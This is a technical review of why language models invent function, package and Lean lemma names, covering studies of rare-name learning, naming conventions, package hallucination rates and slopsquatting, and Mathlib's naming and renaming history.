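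More text can also help a model learn rare words, even though those words then make up a smaller share of the text. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested models with about 150 million weights, trained on either 10 or 100 million words. The models had to prefer a sentence that used a rare word properly over one that didn't, such as one with a cat rather than a boat sleeping on a mat. Scores fell steadily as words became rarer. But for words that had appeared the same number of times in training, the models trained on more text did better on average. This is probably because a model that understands the rest of a sentence better can learn more from each appearance of the word. A code model that knows a library's common functions well may likewise learn more from a single use of a rare one.

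### Remembering the usage without learning the function

A handful of usages can also teach a model the wrong thing. Imagine an audio library with a method `trim_silence`, whose five public uses all come from one person's podcast project:

```python
episode = load("episode_07.wav")
episode = episode.trim_silence(threshold_db=-42, keep_ms=250)
```

The library's developers chose the names `trim_silence`, `threshold_db` and `keep_ms`, and anyone who passes those options by name has to spell them that way. The podcaster chose `episode`, −42 and 250. If all five uses look like this one, they don't show which parts are the library's names and which are the podcaster's choices. In 200 uses by many programmers, `threshold_db` would recur while the variable names and numbers changed.

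A model has learned from other code that variable names differ between files and that argument names usually don't. But each update on these five examples raises the probability of `trim_silence` given all the preceding text, including the word `episode` and the `.wav` file. If someone later asks for help with an interview stored in a variable called `clip`, less of that context is present. The model may then fail to produce `trim_silence`, although it would complete the podcaster's own file correctly. Or it may produce the name and carry over −42, which could cut off a quiet speaker.

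CloudAPIBench could not detect that last mistake because its check ignores argument values. The wrong arguments it did detect could just as easily come from the model guessing as from it memorizing one author's code.

Experiments on biographies show how wide the gap between remembering facts and using them can be. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography with the facts in a fixed order. They then trained the model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

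The model had memorised the biographies, but it could answer almost no questions about the second half. Neither a larger model nor longer training helped. Accuracy improved greatly when each person had several differently worded biographies, or when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a reason by examining the models' internal activity. When trained on varied biographies of each person, the model stored a person's details almost entirely at the tokens of that person's name, so the name was enough to retrieve them. When trained on a single biography of each person, it spread the details over the surrounding words, and the name alone no longer sufficed. A model that has seen `trim_silence` only in the podcaster's file might similarly spread what it learned about the function over the surrounding code. Nobody in these studies examined function names, so this is an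 analogy.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, obtained a similar result by adding facts to two already trained models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. One of the facts was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They trained the model either on the bare statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and short scenarios. They then gave its answers a lenient grade, which required only that the answer include the fact, and a strict grade, which required the right conclusion, for example that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

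After training on the bare statement, the model could often recite the fact without drawing the right conclusion from it, and the lenient scores were 26 to 28 points above the strict ones. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Extending the repetition to 192 training steps did not consistently improve results on the harder questions. The worked scenarios were not essential, because 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

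Popular functions may help a model learn rare ones. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training a model on varied biographies of some people also raised its accuracy on people with only one biography. When they included questions about half of the people in the original training rather than adding them afterwards, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even with one biography each. Code collections contain a similar mixture. A library's popular functions appear both in documentation and in thousands of programs, so a model could learn from them how to turn a description into a call, and might then do the same for a related function it has hardly seen.

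### Copies of the same file

Programmers copy whole projects, and the same tutorials appear on many websites. If fifty people copy the podcast project, a search finds 250 uses of `trim_silence`, enough for CloudAPIBench's highest bin, but the model has still been trained on only one author's way of calling it.

Chang and colleagues compared copies with rewordings by inserting either the same passage ten times or ten different versions of it. They then measured the probability the model gave to a phrase in a sentence. The identical passages raised this probability more, even in test sentences with new wording. However, the model also forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment the two methods had about the same effect. This weakens the case against identical copies somewhat, but only for phrase probabilities. The larger differences in Allen-Zhu and Li and in O'Neill and colleagues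 appeared when a model had to answer questions.

O'Neill and colleagues also found that teaching a model new facts by repetition can make it forget older ones. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty facts, one after another, and then tested it on the first nineteen. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when every fact had been taught as a repeated statement, compared with 46 per cent when every fact had been taught through varied examples. In a follow-up experiment, using varied examples for the later facts raised recall of an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while the way the earlier fact had been taught made no clear difference. The effect is probably much milder in ordinary training, which mixes millions of unrelated tokens into each update.

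Even when the model failed every question about a fact after training on repeated statements, it typically kept 69 per cent of the original increase in the log probability of that statement. Similarly, training could make a rare function's name more probable, but never probable enough for the model to write it.

An exposure may also count for less if it uses a different spelling, such as the Java form `addUserToGroup`. Gaber and colleagues tested an extreme case by giving a model two copies of English that shared no tokens. Facts it read in one copy didn't help it at all in the other. When the copies shared half of each token's internal representation, facts carried over at 83 per cent of their full value. The two spellings of the Amazon function contain the same words and may well share some tokens, so a model probably gets some benefit from the Java version, but it is hard to say how much.

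### Documentation puts the name first

The order of the text matters as well. Python programmers describe a function just below its name:

```python
def trim_silence(self, threshold_db, keep_ms):
    """Remove quiet passages from a recording."""
```

A model that trains on these lines learns to predict the description from the name. Someone who wants help with code usually supplies the description and needs the name:

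```python
# Remove quiet passages from this recording
clip = clip.
```

Training on documentation that gives a function's name before its description does little to teach a model to recall the name from the description. It raises P(description, given the name), but no term in the loss raises P(name, given the description). Models that learn a fact about a person in one order often fail when a question reverses it, which researchers call the *reversal curse*. A model might therefore explain correctly what `trim_silence` does but fail to produce its name when someone needs that function.

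Programs that use a function often put a comment above the call, which is the helpful order. But few programs call a rare function, so a model may know it mainly from its documentation. The reversal problem would then be worst for the functions the model has seen least. In Java and Lean, by contrast, the descriptive comment goes above the name, which should help, although in Lean the formal statement of a lemma still comes after its name.

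In most of the fact experiments, the rare name is already in the question, and the answer is usually an ordinary word. Lu and Zhang give the model a person's name and ask for the birth city, and Gaber and colleagues give it the word "Arqous" and ask what the spice comes from. When a programmer asks for code, the model has to produce the rare name itself, token by token. The exposure counts from these experiments may therefore be too low for functions whose names are hard to guess.

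CloudAPIBench tests models in the harder direction, from a function's description to the call. Some failures on rare functions could come from this reversal rather than from too few exposures. To find out, one could take functions that appear only in documentation and ask the same model what each function does and, separately, which function does that job. If the model answered the first question well and the second badly, it would have learned about the functions without being able to call them.

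## How invented names are built from naming patterns

A model that cannot recall a function's name can usually still build a plausible one, because it has seen thousands of other names that follow the same conventions. Jain and colleagues give an example from CodeGemma-7B. The task used Microsoft's library for Service Fabric, a system that runs applications on groups of machines, and the model continued from the final dot:

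```python
# Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment
response = client.get_latest_upgrade_details(...)
```

The library has no `get_latest_upgrade_details`. The method for this job is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

### From a comment to a name

Python libraries usually write function names in lower case with underscores between the words, and cloud functions tend to start with a verb such as `get` or `delete`. The first four words of the comment already fit this convention, so joining them with underscores gives the invented name. The remaining words, "compose deployment", went into an argument called `deployment_name`. The model also passed `resource_group_name` and `cluster_name`, neither of which comes from the comment. Many other Azure functions take a `resource_group_name`, so the model probably carried it over from them.

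In the actual name, the library's developers put the thing being upgraded straight after the verb, left out "latest" and "details", and ended with `progress`, a word that does not appear in the comment.

This account is an inference from the finished name, since nobody examined the model's internal activity as it wrote, but it fits how a model chooses tokens. The probabilities in this table are made up for illustration, and each is for a token given the tokens above it in the same column.

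| Step | Invented name | Probability | Real name | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get` | 0.90 | `get` | 0.90 |
| 2 | `_latest` | 0.40 | `_compose` | 0.15 |
| 3 | `_upgrade` | 0.85 | `_deployment` | 0.90 |
| 4 | `_details` | 0.60 | `_upgrade` | 0.50 |
| 5 | `(` | 0.90 | `_progress` | 0.05 |
| 6 | | | `(` | 0.90 |
| Whole name | | 0.165 | | 0.003 |

The invented name diverges from the real one at step 2, where the next word of the comment makes `_latest` more likely. Once the model has written that token, it can no longer produce the real name, because it can only add to what it has written. Even if it had written `_compose`, at step 5 it would probably have written `_details` or `_status` instead of `_progress`, which would have produced a different invented name.

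The table also shows why partial learning may not help. Suppose a few exposures raise the probability of `_progress` from 0.05 to 0.50. The real name becomes ten times as likely, but a model that always takes the most probable token still writes `_latest` at step 2 and never reaches `_progress`.

The same process can produce the name of a real function that does the wrong job. In another example from Jain and colleagues, the task needed `get_deployed_application_health`, but CodeGemma-7B called `get_application_health`. The shorter name exists, so the researchers classed the error as the wrong function rather than an invented one, although the model may have arrived at this name in much the same way as it does invented ones.

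Models can invent arguments this way even when the function is common. CodeGemma-7B correctly called Amazon's `complete_lifecycle_action` but passed it a `LifecycleHookToken`. The function accepts a `LifecycleHookName` and a `LifecycleActionToken`, and the invented argument combines the beginning of the first with the end of the second.

Package names in the Go language show a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar parts. Go identifies a package by a web address, often one on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that models usually started with a real site that hosts Go packages but often got the rest of the address wrong. More than half of the GitHub addresses they wrote led to no package.

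### Rare names that a model can guess

Building a name from a description also produces correct names. CloudAPIBench's comment for `send_dtmf_tones` is "Send DTMF tones to the current call", and its first three words are the function's name. The letters "dtmf" are rare in code, but the model can copy them from the comment. Another rare function, `get_network_resources`, is only slightly harder to guess, because the model has to leave out "details of" from its comment. Jain and colleagues do not print any model's answers for these two functions, so it isn't clear how often models guessed the names.

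This suggests that models should fail most often on rare names with irregular wording. A model can guess a rare name that closely follows the description, and it can remember an irregular name that appears often enough, but it can do neither when a name is both rare and irregular. If this is right, GPT-4o's roughly 103 valid calls out of 267 on rare functions should be mostly to functions whose names are easy to guess.

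No published study appears to have tested this prediction. CloudAPIBench has most of the necessary data but does not sort the names by regularity. A simple measure of regularity would be the share of a name's words that appear in the comment, but it could mislead. Four of the five words in `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress` appear in its comment, but CodeGemma-7B still failed because it also had to select the right words and put them in the right order.

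It would be better to measure the probability that a model trained before the library's release assigns to the real name, given the comment. That model could not have memorised the name, so the probability would show how guessable the name is. Researchers could then compare guessable and unguessable names that have the same number of exposures. Guessability probably varies a good deal between libraries, and Mathlib's names should be among the easiest to guess because a lemma's name often describes what the lemma states.

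There is some evidence that models rely on descriptive names when they read them. Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, gave models lists of functions for answering questions about databases. The models worked as agents, making one call at a time and seeing the result before choosing the next. The researchers then repeated the test with every function renamed `FUNC_0`, `FUNC_1` and so on, and every argument renamed in the same way, but kept the functions' descriptions in the prompt.

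In a collection where each function had a specific description, the agents completed about 3 per cent fewer tasks. For example, the original name of a function for a county's free-meal ratio mostly repeated its description. In two collections with more general functions, such as one that filters any table, the completion rate fell almost to zero, but it had started at only 5 to 17 per cent. The agents were also given the names, so the experiment shows how much they relied on names to choose a function, not how they would invent one.

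### Borrowing from similar libraries

A model can also take a name, or part of one, from a related library. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 Python files written by models that included Mistral and DeepSeek. One file imported a class called `OpenAIGym` from OpenAI's Python library. That library has no such class, but OpenAI once released a toolkit called Gym as a separate package.

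Of the 228 import errors in those files, only 28 involved something that did not exist. The most common error, with 93 cases, was importing a real class or function from the wrong part of a library. Many of these locations were probably correct once, because the files used LangChain and other libraries whose developers often reorganise them. For example, models imported `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models`, although it now belongs to `langchain_openai`.

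Similarity better explains a mistake with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Its `GaussianMixture` class sorts data points into groups, as do the algorithms in `sklearn.cluster`, but the class is in `sklearn.mixture`. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) found that models often tried to import it from `sklearn.cluster`, though GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large consistently avoided the mistake.

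Models also borrow functions from other programming languages. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) cites a finding that models writing Hazel, a little-used language, often use library functions from the better-known OCaml and Elm. *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (2025) describes models that, when translating a program, invented a counterpart in the new language for a function that existed only in the old one. A plain description of the program's steps could help them find a suitable real function, partly because the description left out the old function's name.

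It is hard to say how common borrowing is. In the hand-checked sample from Liu and colleagues, only 0.25 per cent of the hallucinated snippets, about three of 1,212, mixed similar libraries or different versions of one library. A program that drew part of a chart with Matplotlib and part with Plotly would be an example. However, that category covers clashes between parts of a program. A single function name borrowed from another library would probably count as an error of library knowledge, a much larger category that the study did not divide by source.

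A model may use the same invented name repeatedly. In *Chemical classification program synthesis using generative artificial intelligence*, Mungall, Malik and colleagues (2025) had six models write programs that use the chemistry library RDKit to recognise classes of molecules. The programs generally contained no invented functions, but Claude frequently used one called `rdDecomposition`. The researchers could not find it in RDKit's released code or its repository history.

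The name fits the library's style. RDKit has real modules named `rdMolDescriptors` and `rdRGroupDecomposition`, and removing `RGroup` from the second gives Claude's version. Nobody has shown that the name arose this way, but a random error would probably produce a different name each time, so the repetition suggests that something in the model's training makes this name more likely.

### Packages that do not exist

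The largest counts of invented names are for whole packages. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026. For the November 2026 version, Churilov checked every name against the live PyPI (Python) and npm (JavaScript) registries. The table gives invented packages as a percentage of all package mentions.

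| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

The newer models had not improved on GPT-4 Turbo, the best commercial model in the earlier study, which had a rate of 3.59 per cent. The large gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least for DeepSeek. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since the prompts had been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have trained on them.

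Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7 per cent of the Python packages suggested by eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion weights, did not exist.

Churilov avoids printing names that an attacker could use, but some examples are safe to print because they begin with a scope, a prefix that npm lets an organisation reserve. Claude Haiku 4.5 imported the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger` in a program that also used the real `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. After the scope, both names contain the word "exporter", then a kind of data, then where the data goes. When asked for a tool that draws a diagram of a database, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the nonexistent `@dbml/sql-to-dbml` for converting the database's description and supplied a link for the package.

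### The same invented names from different models

Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. They make up less than 5 per cent of the 2,282 different names in the results, but 42 per cent of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Models guessing independently and at random would almost never agree so often.

Churilov suggests two explanations. First, AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a tutorial that calls a package by an informal name could lead all the models to make the same mistake. Second, a Python package's name can differ from the name that programs import, which makes such confusion easy. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives the example of an image library that programmers install as `Pillow` but import as `PIL`. This difference can also mislead researchers. In Churilov's earlier, longer list of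 shared names, 26 entries turned out to come from correct import statements.

The models may also have extended the same naming convention too far. Programs written with Ember, a JavaScript framework for websites, import from `@ember/service`, which looks like a separate package. Ember includes that module only in its main package, so installing it separately fails. Four of the 104 shared names use the `@ember` scope.

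If the mistake was already in the training text, the model may be remembering the name rather than building it. Searching a public training collection for the 104 names would help distinguish these explanations, because names that never appear there are more likely to come from a shared convention, but Churilov did not do this. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the most invented names in common, 344 of the 1,005 that either produced. Churilov leaves open whether shared text or similar naming patterns caused the overlap.

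Fifty-four of the 104 names differ from a real package by a single added, removed or changed character. Some near matches are bound to happen by chance, so this is weaker evidence that models start from real names than it looks. *SpellBound* (2020) found 9,371 npm packages with three-character names, while there are only 17,576 possible three-letter combinations. Npm now has about 4.2 million packages. When Churilov allowed two edits instead of one, 81 of the 104 names matched a real package. Churilov doesn't report how many plausible names that no model suggested would also match, and that number is needed to judge the figure of 54.

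Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, report that invented package names also often resemble real ones in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. After excluding names that were parts of Rust's standard library, they found that 86 per cent of mentions of invented packages were within five edits of a real name, and 33 per cent lacked a hyphen that the real name has. Of the most frequent invented names, 39 per cent resembled names from other languages or systems.

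These figures may be unreliable because the study treated the first part of a path such as `a::b` as a package, but Rust also uses this notation for types. Several of the paper's examples of missing hyphens are the names of real Rust types in lower case, so the study probably counted some correct code as errors. That might explain why model size made almost no difference. The rate was about 20 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder with either half a billion or 32 billion weights.

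Most invented names come from only one model. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, this was true of 81 per cent of the different names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used prompts from real chatbot conversations, found that newer models tended to make one-off mistakes instead of producing the same wrong package. This is compatible with Churilov's results, in which a small set of shared names recurs often and a much larger set is specific to individual models.

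### Why Python now has the higher rate

All five of Churilov's models invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Spracklen and colleagues had found the opposite in older models and blamed the number and disorder of npm's package names. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's fairly uniform style, whereas Python package names mix single words, hyphens, underscores and dots. More ways of joining the same words would give a model more plausible wrong names to produce.

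The explanation fits the idea that irregular names are harder to guess, but nobody has tested it directly. The two sets of prompts may also have called for packages of different popularity, which neither study controlled for. Packages with separate import names do not seem to explain the whole difference, because it remained after Churilov used a list of common import names to find and remove 54 such names. Churilov may still have counted some rarer ones as inventions.

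### What happened to the names on the registries

In an attack that security researchers call *slopsquatting*, an attacker registers an invented package name to spread malicious code. A name that all five models invent is especially useful to attackers because one malicious package could reach the users of several companies' models. However, attackers cannot register every invented name. For example, only Ember's owners can publish under `@ember`, and PyPI prohibits some names altogether.

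Churilov sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, in April 2026. The list became public by mistake the next day and stayed public for about six months. This made it possible to compare names that attackers could have read in the list with names that nobody had published.

By November, people had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1 per cent of each group. Churilov's main test, which compared the shared names with similar names that exactly four models had invented, also found no sign that publication led to more registrations. But the groups were small, so the test could reliably detect only a rise from 1 per cent to about 10.5 per cent or more.

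Researchers and companies also reserve names to keep them out of attackers' hands, so a registration does not prove that someone planned an attack. The one registered name from the published list belonged to an empty package. Of the 24 other names, one had contained malware that npm removed, and one was openly described as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files in the remaining 22.

At least 23 of the other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages. The registries later removed these packages, most or all of them before Churilov ran the models.

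## Invented lemma names in Lean and other proof assistants

A Python program can run for months with an invented name on a line that never executes. Lean checks every line, so one invented lemma is enough to make it reject a proof. Suppose a model gets each citation wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A proof with k citations then contains at least one wrong name with probability

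1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each lemma citation had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a proof with 20 citations would fail 64 per cent of the time. Real errors probably cluster, because a model that gets one lemma name wrong may also get related names wrong, and clustering would lower this figure. Even so, a modest error rate per citation can make most long proofs fail.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counts 254,173 theorems, definitions and other declarations written by Mathlib's contributors. The contributors follow shared naming rules, which help a model guess the name of a lemma it has never seen but also lead it to produce convincing names for lemmas that do not exist.

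### Names that describe a theorem

The naming guide for Mathlib gives a word for each mathematical symbol, such as `eq` for =, `mem` for ∈ and `iff` for ↔ ("if and only if"). An author names a theorem by writing down these words in the order the symbols appear in its statement, so *library style*, an early guide for Lean, recommends `neg_mul_neg` rather than `mul_neg_neg` for a lemma about −a × −b.

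If a theorem has hypotheses, its name gives the conclusion first and introduces the hypotheses with `of`. For example, the lemma `lt_of_succ_le` states that one number is less than another (`lt`) if the first number's successor is less than or equal to the second (`succ_le`). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, defended this order in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), arguing that people think about the conclusion first and then the hypotheses in turn.

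These rules do not settle every name, because the guide lets authors leave words out. It notes that they often omit `eq` and the hypotheses, and sometimes `iff` together with everything after it. The effect is visible in a single file about convex hulls, LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Analysis.Convex.Hull*. (LeanSearch is a search site for Mathlib, and conv(s) in the table stands for the convex hull of a set s.)

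| Statement | Name in Mathlib |
|---|---|
| conv(s) is convex | `convex_convexHull` |
| conv(∅) = ∅ | `convexHull_empty` |
| conv(s) = ∅ if and only if s = ∅ | `convexHull_empty_iff` |
| conv(s) = s if and only if s is convex | `convexHull_eq_self` |
| x is in conv(s) if and only if x is in every convex set containing s | `mem_convexHull_iff` |
| conv(s) is the intersection of all convex sets containing s | `convexHull_eq_iInter` |

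The third name has `iff` but no `eq`, and the fourth has `eq` but no `iff`. A model that applied the rules consistently might write `convexHull_eq_empty_iff` and `convexHull_eq_self_iff`, which would be reasonable names but aren't in that file.

Word order can vary too. The name `convex_convexHull` puts the property before the thing that has it. For injective functions (those that never send two different inputs to the same output), the preferred order in Mathlib puts the property last. Morrison's *chore(*): regularize naming using injective* changed many names of the form `injective_X` to `X_injective`.

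A model can easily apply a naming pattern where it doesn't belong. In an example from *FATE*, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 needed the fact that the kernel of a map between groups is a normal subgroup. It cited `MonoidHom.ker_normal`, but Mathlib calls the lemma `MonoidHom.normal_ker`. The model's version uses the right words but puts the property last, which would be correct for injectivity. The model may have copied the order from injectivity lemmas, but that is a guess.

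### One letter in the convex hull lemma

The invented lemma `convexHull_eq_sInter` from *Construction-Verification* is an even closer miss. For a set C of points in n-dimensional space, the model had to prove

```lean
(⋂ (S : Set (Fin n → ℝ)) (_ : C ⊆ S) (_ : Convex ℝ S), S) = convexHull ℝ C
```

The left side is the intersection of all sets S that contain C and are convex. The model's whole proof was `exact (convexHull_eq_sInter C).symm`, where `.symm` swaps the two sides of an equation. Mathlib already has the fact it needed:

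```lean
theorem convexHull_eq_iInter :
    convexHull 𝕜 s = ⋂ (t : Set E) (_ : s ⊆ t) (_ : Convex 𝕜 t), t
```

This lemma states the model's goal with the sides swapped, except that it uses different letters for the sets and a more general number system, 𝕜. The model was right to try a one-line proof, but it wrote the lemma's name with an `s` in place of an `i`.

`iInter` and `sInter` are two ways of writing an intersection. The `i` stands for "indexed", and `iInter` intersects over each set t that meets the conditions. The `s` stands for "set", and with `sInter` the person writing the statement first gathers the sets into a collection and then intersects them. A mathematician would rarely care about the difference, but Lean treats them as different expressions.

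LeanSearch lists similar real lemmas with both endings, `convex_sInter` and `convex_iInter`. Each states that an intersection of convex sets is convex, for a different way of writing the intersection. The definition of `convexHull` cites `convex_sInter`, so "convexHull" and "sInter" appear side by side in the source. Older text may also matter, because Lean 3, the version before the current Lean 4, used `sInter` but called the indexed form `Inter`. Text from that time therefore contains the wrong ending, `sInter`, but not the right one, `iInter`. Any of these could have made `sInter` more probable, though nobody has traced the error to its cause.

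Changing the letter alone would not have fixed the proof. According to the documentation page *Convex hull*, `convexHull_eq_iInter` also requires the user to specify the number system, which the model left out. The correct line is `exact (convexHull_eq_iInter ℝ C).symm`. The model therefore made two mistakes, but the error count would include only the invented name.

### How rarely most lemmas appear

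The name `convexHull_eq_iInter` appears only twice in the file that defines it, once in the lemma's statement and once in the proof of `mem_convexHull_iff`. Many Mathlib lemma names appear even less often.

Asher and Pellegrino counted how many other declarations refer to each declaration in Mathlib. The most used 1 per cent, about 2,500 declarations, receive 57 per cent of all references. Only 29 per cent of declarations are used outside the file that defines them. A larger share of declarations go unused in Mathlib than in any of the six other Lean libraries they studied. They explain that a reference library includes results for its users, whether or not its own proofs use them.

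Their averages allow a rough estimate of how many theorems have no uses. They counted the intermediate claims inside each proof and found an average of 0.28 for theorems that something else in Mathlib uses, 0.09 for theorems that nothing uses, and 0.21 overall. If u is the share of theorems in use, then

0.28u + 0.09(1 − u) = 0.21,

which gives u ≈ 0.63. Nothing else in Mathlib uses the remaining 37 per cent or so. Because the published averages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 32 to 42 per cent.

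Asher and Pellegrino also classify 29 per cent of theorems as single-use. If that is a share of all theorems, only about a third are used two or more times. Declarations used exactly once make up 31 per cent of Mathlib's text.

Even these figures overstate how often the names appear in writing, because the researchers counted references in the compiled library, where Lean has filled in what the source code leaves implicit. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined a February 2026 snapshot with 308,129 declarations and about 8.4 million links from one declaration to another that it uses. They found that 74.2 per cent of these links do not appear in the source.

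In a + 0 = a, for example, the author types a plus sign and a zero, and Lean inserts references to the definitions of addition and zero for that kind of number. Proof commands also leave out names. The command `simp` searches a large set of lemmas for ones that simplify the current statement, so a proof consisting only of `simp` may rely on several lemmas whose names are missing from the proof's source text, which is what the model is trained on.

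About 2.2 million links, a quarter of the total, are visible, an average of seven per declaration. This average is a poor guide to a typical lemma because popular declarations receive most of the links. The second most cited declaration in the network is `Eq.refl`, the fact that everything equals itself, with 69,580 citations. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a famous result about division with remainders, is not in the top hundred.

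Some theorem names do not appear in the source where a reader would look for their definitions. Many theorems about multiplication have a counterpart about addition, and Mathlib's authors usually write only the multiplication version. They put the instruction `to_additive` above it, and Lean generates the addition version and its name. For instance, Lean generated `Finset.sum_add_distrib`, which splits a sum of sums in two, from `Finset.prod_mul_distrib`, which does the same for products. The generated name appears in the source only where another proof cites it or an author mentions it.

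Li and colleagues include generated declarations such as these twins, whereas Asher and Pellegrino leave them out. This partly explains why Asher and Pellegrino's snapshot has fewer declarations, even though it is later and the library was growing. The studies also differ in other rules, so the difference between their totals does not equal the number of generated lemmas.

If Mathlib's source were the only text about Lean, most of its theorems would probably fall into CloudAPIBench's lowest-frequency bin (0 to 10 occurrences). Training data also includes copies of the source, documentation pages, forum posts and other Lean projects, so the real counts are higher. Neither study searched a model's training text, and no published experiment appears to have grouped Mathlib's lemmas by how often they occur there and compared models' accuracy across the groups. The claim that rarity causes invented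 lemma names is therefore an inference from the results for cloud functions and from how seldom most lemmas appear.

An older benchmark, *LeanDojo* (2023), comes fairly close to such an experiment. Yang and colleagues built it from Mathlib's proofs, which they split into training and test sets in two ways, once at random and once so that every test proof used at least one premise that no training proof used. Without a search tool, their model proved 47.6 per cent of the test theorems under the random split and 23.2 per cent under the second.

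The unfamiliar premises may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4 fell from 29.0 to 7.4 per cent even though the researchers had not trained it on either division. Theorems that need such premises may be harder, or GPT-4 may have seen those premises less often in its own training text. Moreover, the test measured whether models completed proofs, and a model can fail to do so for many reasons besides a wrong name.

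### Lemmas that changed their names

Lean 4 is not compatible with Lean 3, so volunteers had to translate all of Mathlib, and they changed its naming style in the process. The Lean 3 edition of Mathlib's *Convex hull* page lists the definition `convex_hull` and the lemma `subset_convex_hull`, which are `convexHull` and `subset_convexHull` in Lean 4. Definitions now join their words with capital letters, while underscores still separate the parts of a lemma's name.

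The new style took time to settle. In October 2022, Buzzard (2022) mentioned in *naming conventions* a rumour that the community had still not decided on capital letters in theorem names. Text from those months may therefore contain spellings that match neither the old library nor the present one.

The old edition's proofs cite many of the same theorems, often in nearly the same words, so a model can probably learn something about the current names from them. But they also make the model more likely to produce the old spellings. It could even write `convex_hull_eq_iInter`, which joins an old-style first half to a new-style second half and has never been correct in either version.

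Contributors have also renamed lemmas to follow the naming rules. *Renaming monotonicity of powers lemmas* covered 58 at once. A smaller change by AdrianDoM, *chore(group_theory/coset): rename lemmas to follow naming conventions*, is more awkward for a model. Two lemmas about subgroups, `normal_of_eq_cosets` and `eq_cosets_of_normal`, had their conclusions after `of` instead of before it. The lemmas are converses of each other, so the correct name for each was the one the other already had.

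A proof written before that change cites a name that still looks right but now refers to the converse. Checking whether the name exists would not reveal the problem, because both names exist. Lean would report an error only when the lemma failed to fit the proof.

After most renamings, Mathlib keeps the old name for some months as an alias that still works but produces a warning. The same proof can therefore pass in one version and fail in a later one. *FATE* used a different version of Mathlib for each of its three problem sets, the one current when the researchers wrote that set. The error counts from *FATE* and similar benchmarks don't separate names that once existed from names that never did, so their totals for nonexistent lemmas include an unknown number of outdated names.

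### How often wrong names spoil proofs

Three benchmarks have examined why models fail at Lean. In all three, the model received a theorem and had to write the whole proof without searching Mathlib or seeing the compiler's response. It could make several attempts, but each started from scratch. People now usually let models search and recompile, and AI systems have written Lean libraries of millions of lines that compile. The results below show what models know of Mathlib without that help.

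*Construction-Verification* gives the clearest count of invented names. It classified by hand 3,189 error messages caused by proofs from DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model from January 2025. Of these, 1,512 (47 per cent) concerned theorems or definitions that do not exist. Another 33 per cent arose because the model misused real theorems or proof commands, and most of the rest came from proofs it left unfinished.

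These figures are shares of error messages rather than proofs, so a proof that cites the same invented lemma five times may produce five messages, and an early error can hide later ones. The problems also came from applied mathematics, including optimisation and probability, where models may have fewer examples to learn from. The newer models in the study solved at most 6 per cent of the 200 problems in 16 attempts.

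*FATE* counted proofs instead, and only those in which the model's mathematics was correct. Models typically worked out an argument in ordinary language before translating it into Lean. Experts read these arguments for 100 difficult algebra problems and found 71 correct ones from DeepSeek-R1 and 39 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised in Lean. They then looked for errors in the Lean versions of the correct arguments.

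| Kind of error | DeepSeek-R1 (71 proofs) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (39 proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent or misused theorems and definitions | 70 | 35 |
| Misunderstanding of Lean itself | 70 | 36 |
| Lean proof departs from the model's own argument | 0 | 3 |

Almost every proof contained a mistake about the library, but the first row includes misapplied real lemmas as well as invented ones. The names may also have mattered less than this suggests, because only one of DeepSeek-R1's 71 proofs and three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 39 were free of mistakes about Lean itself (second row). Correcting every mistake about the library would therefore have fixed at most four of the 110 proofs.

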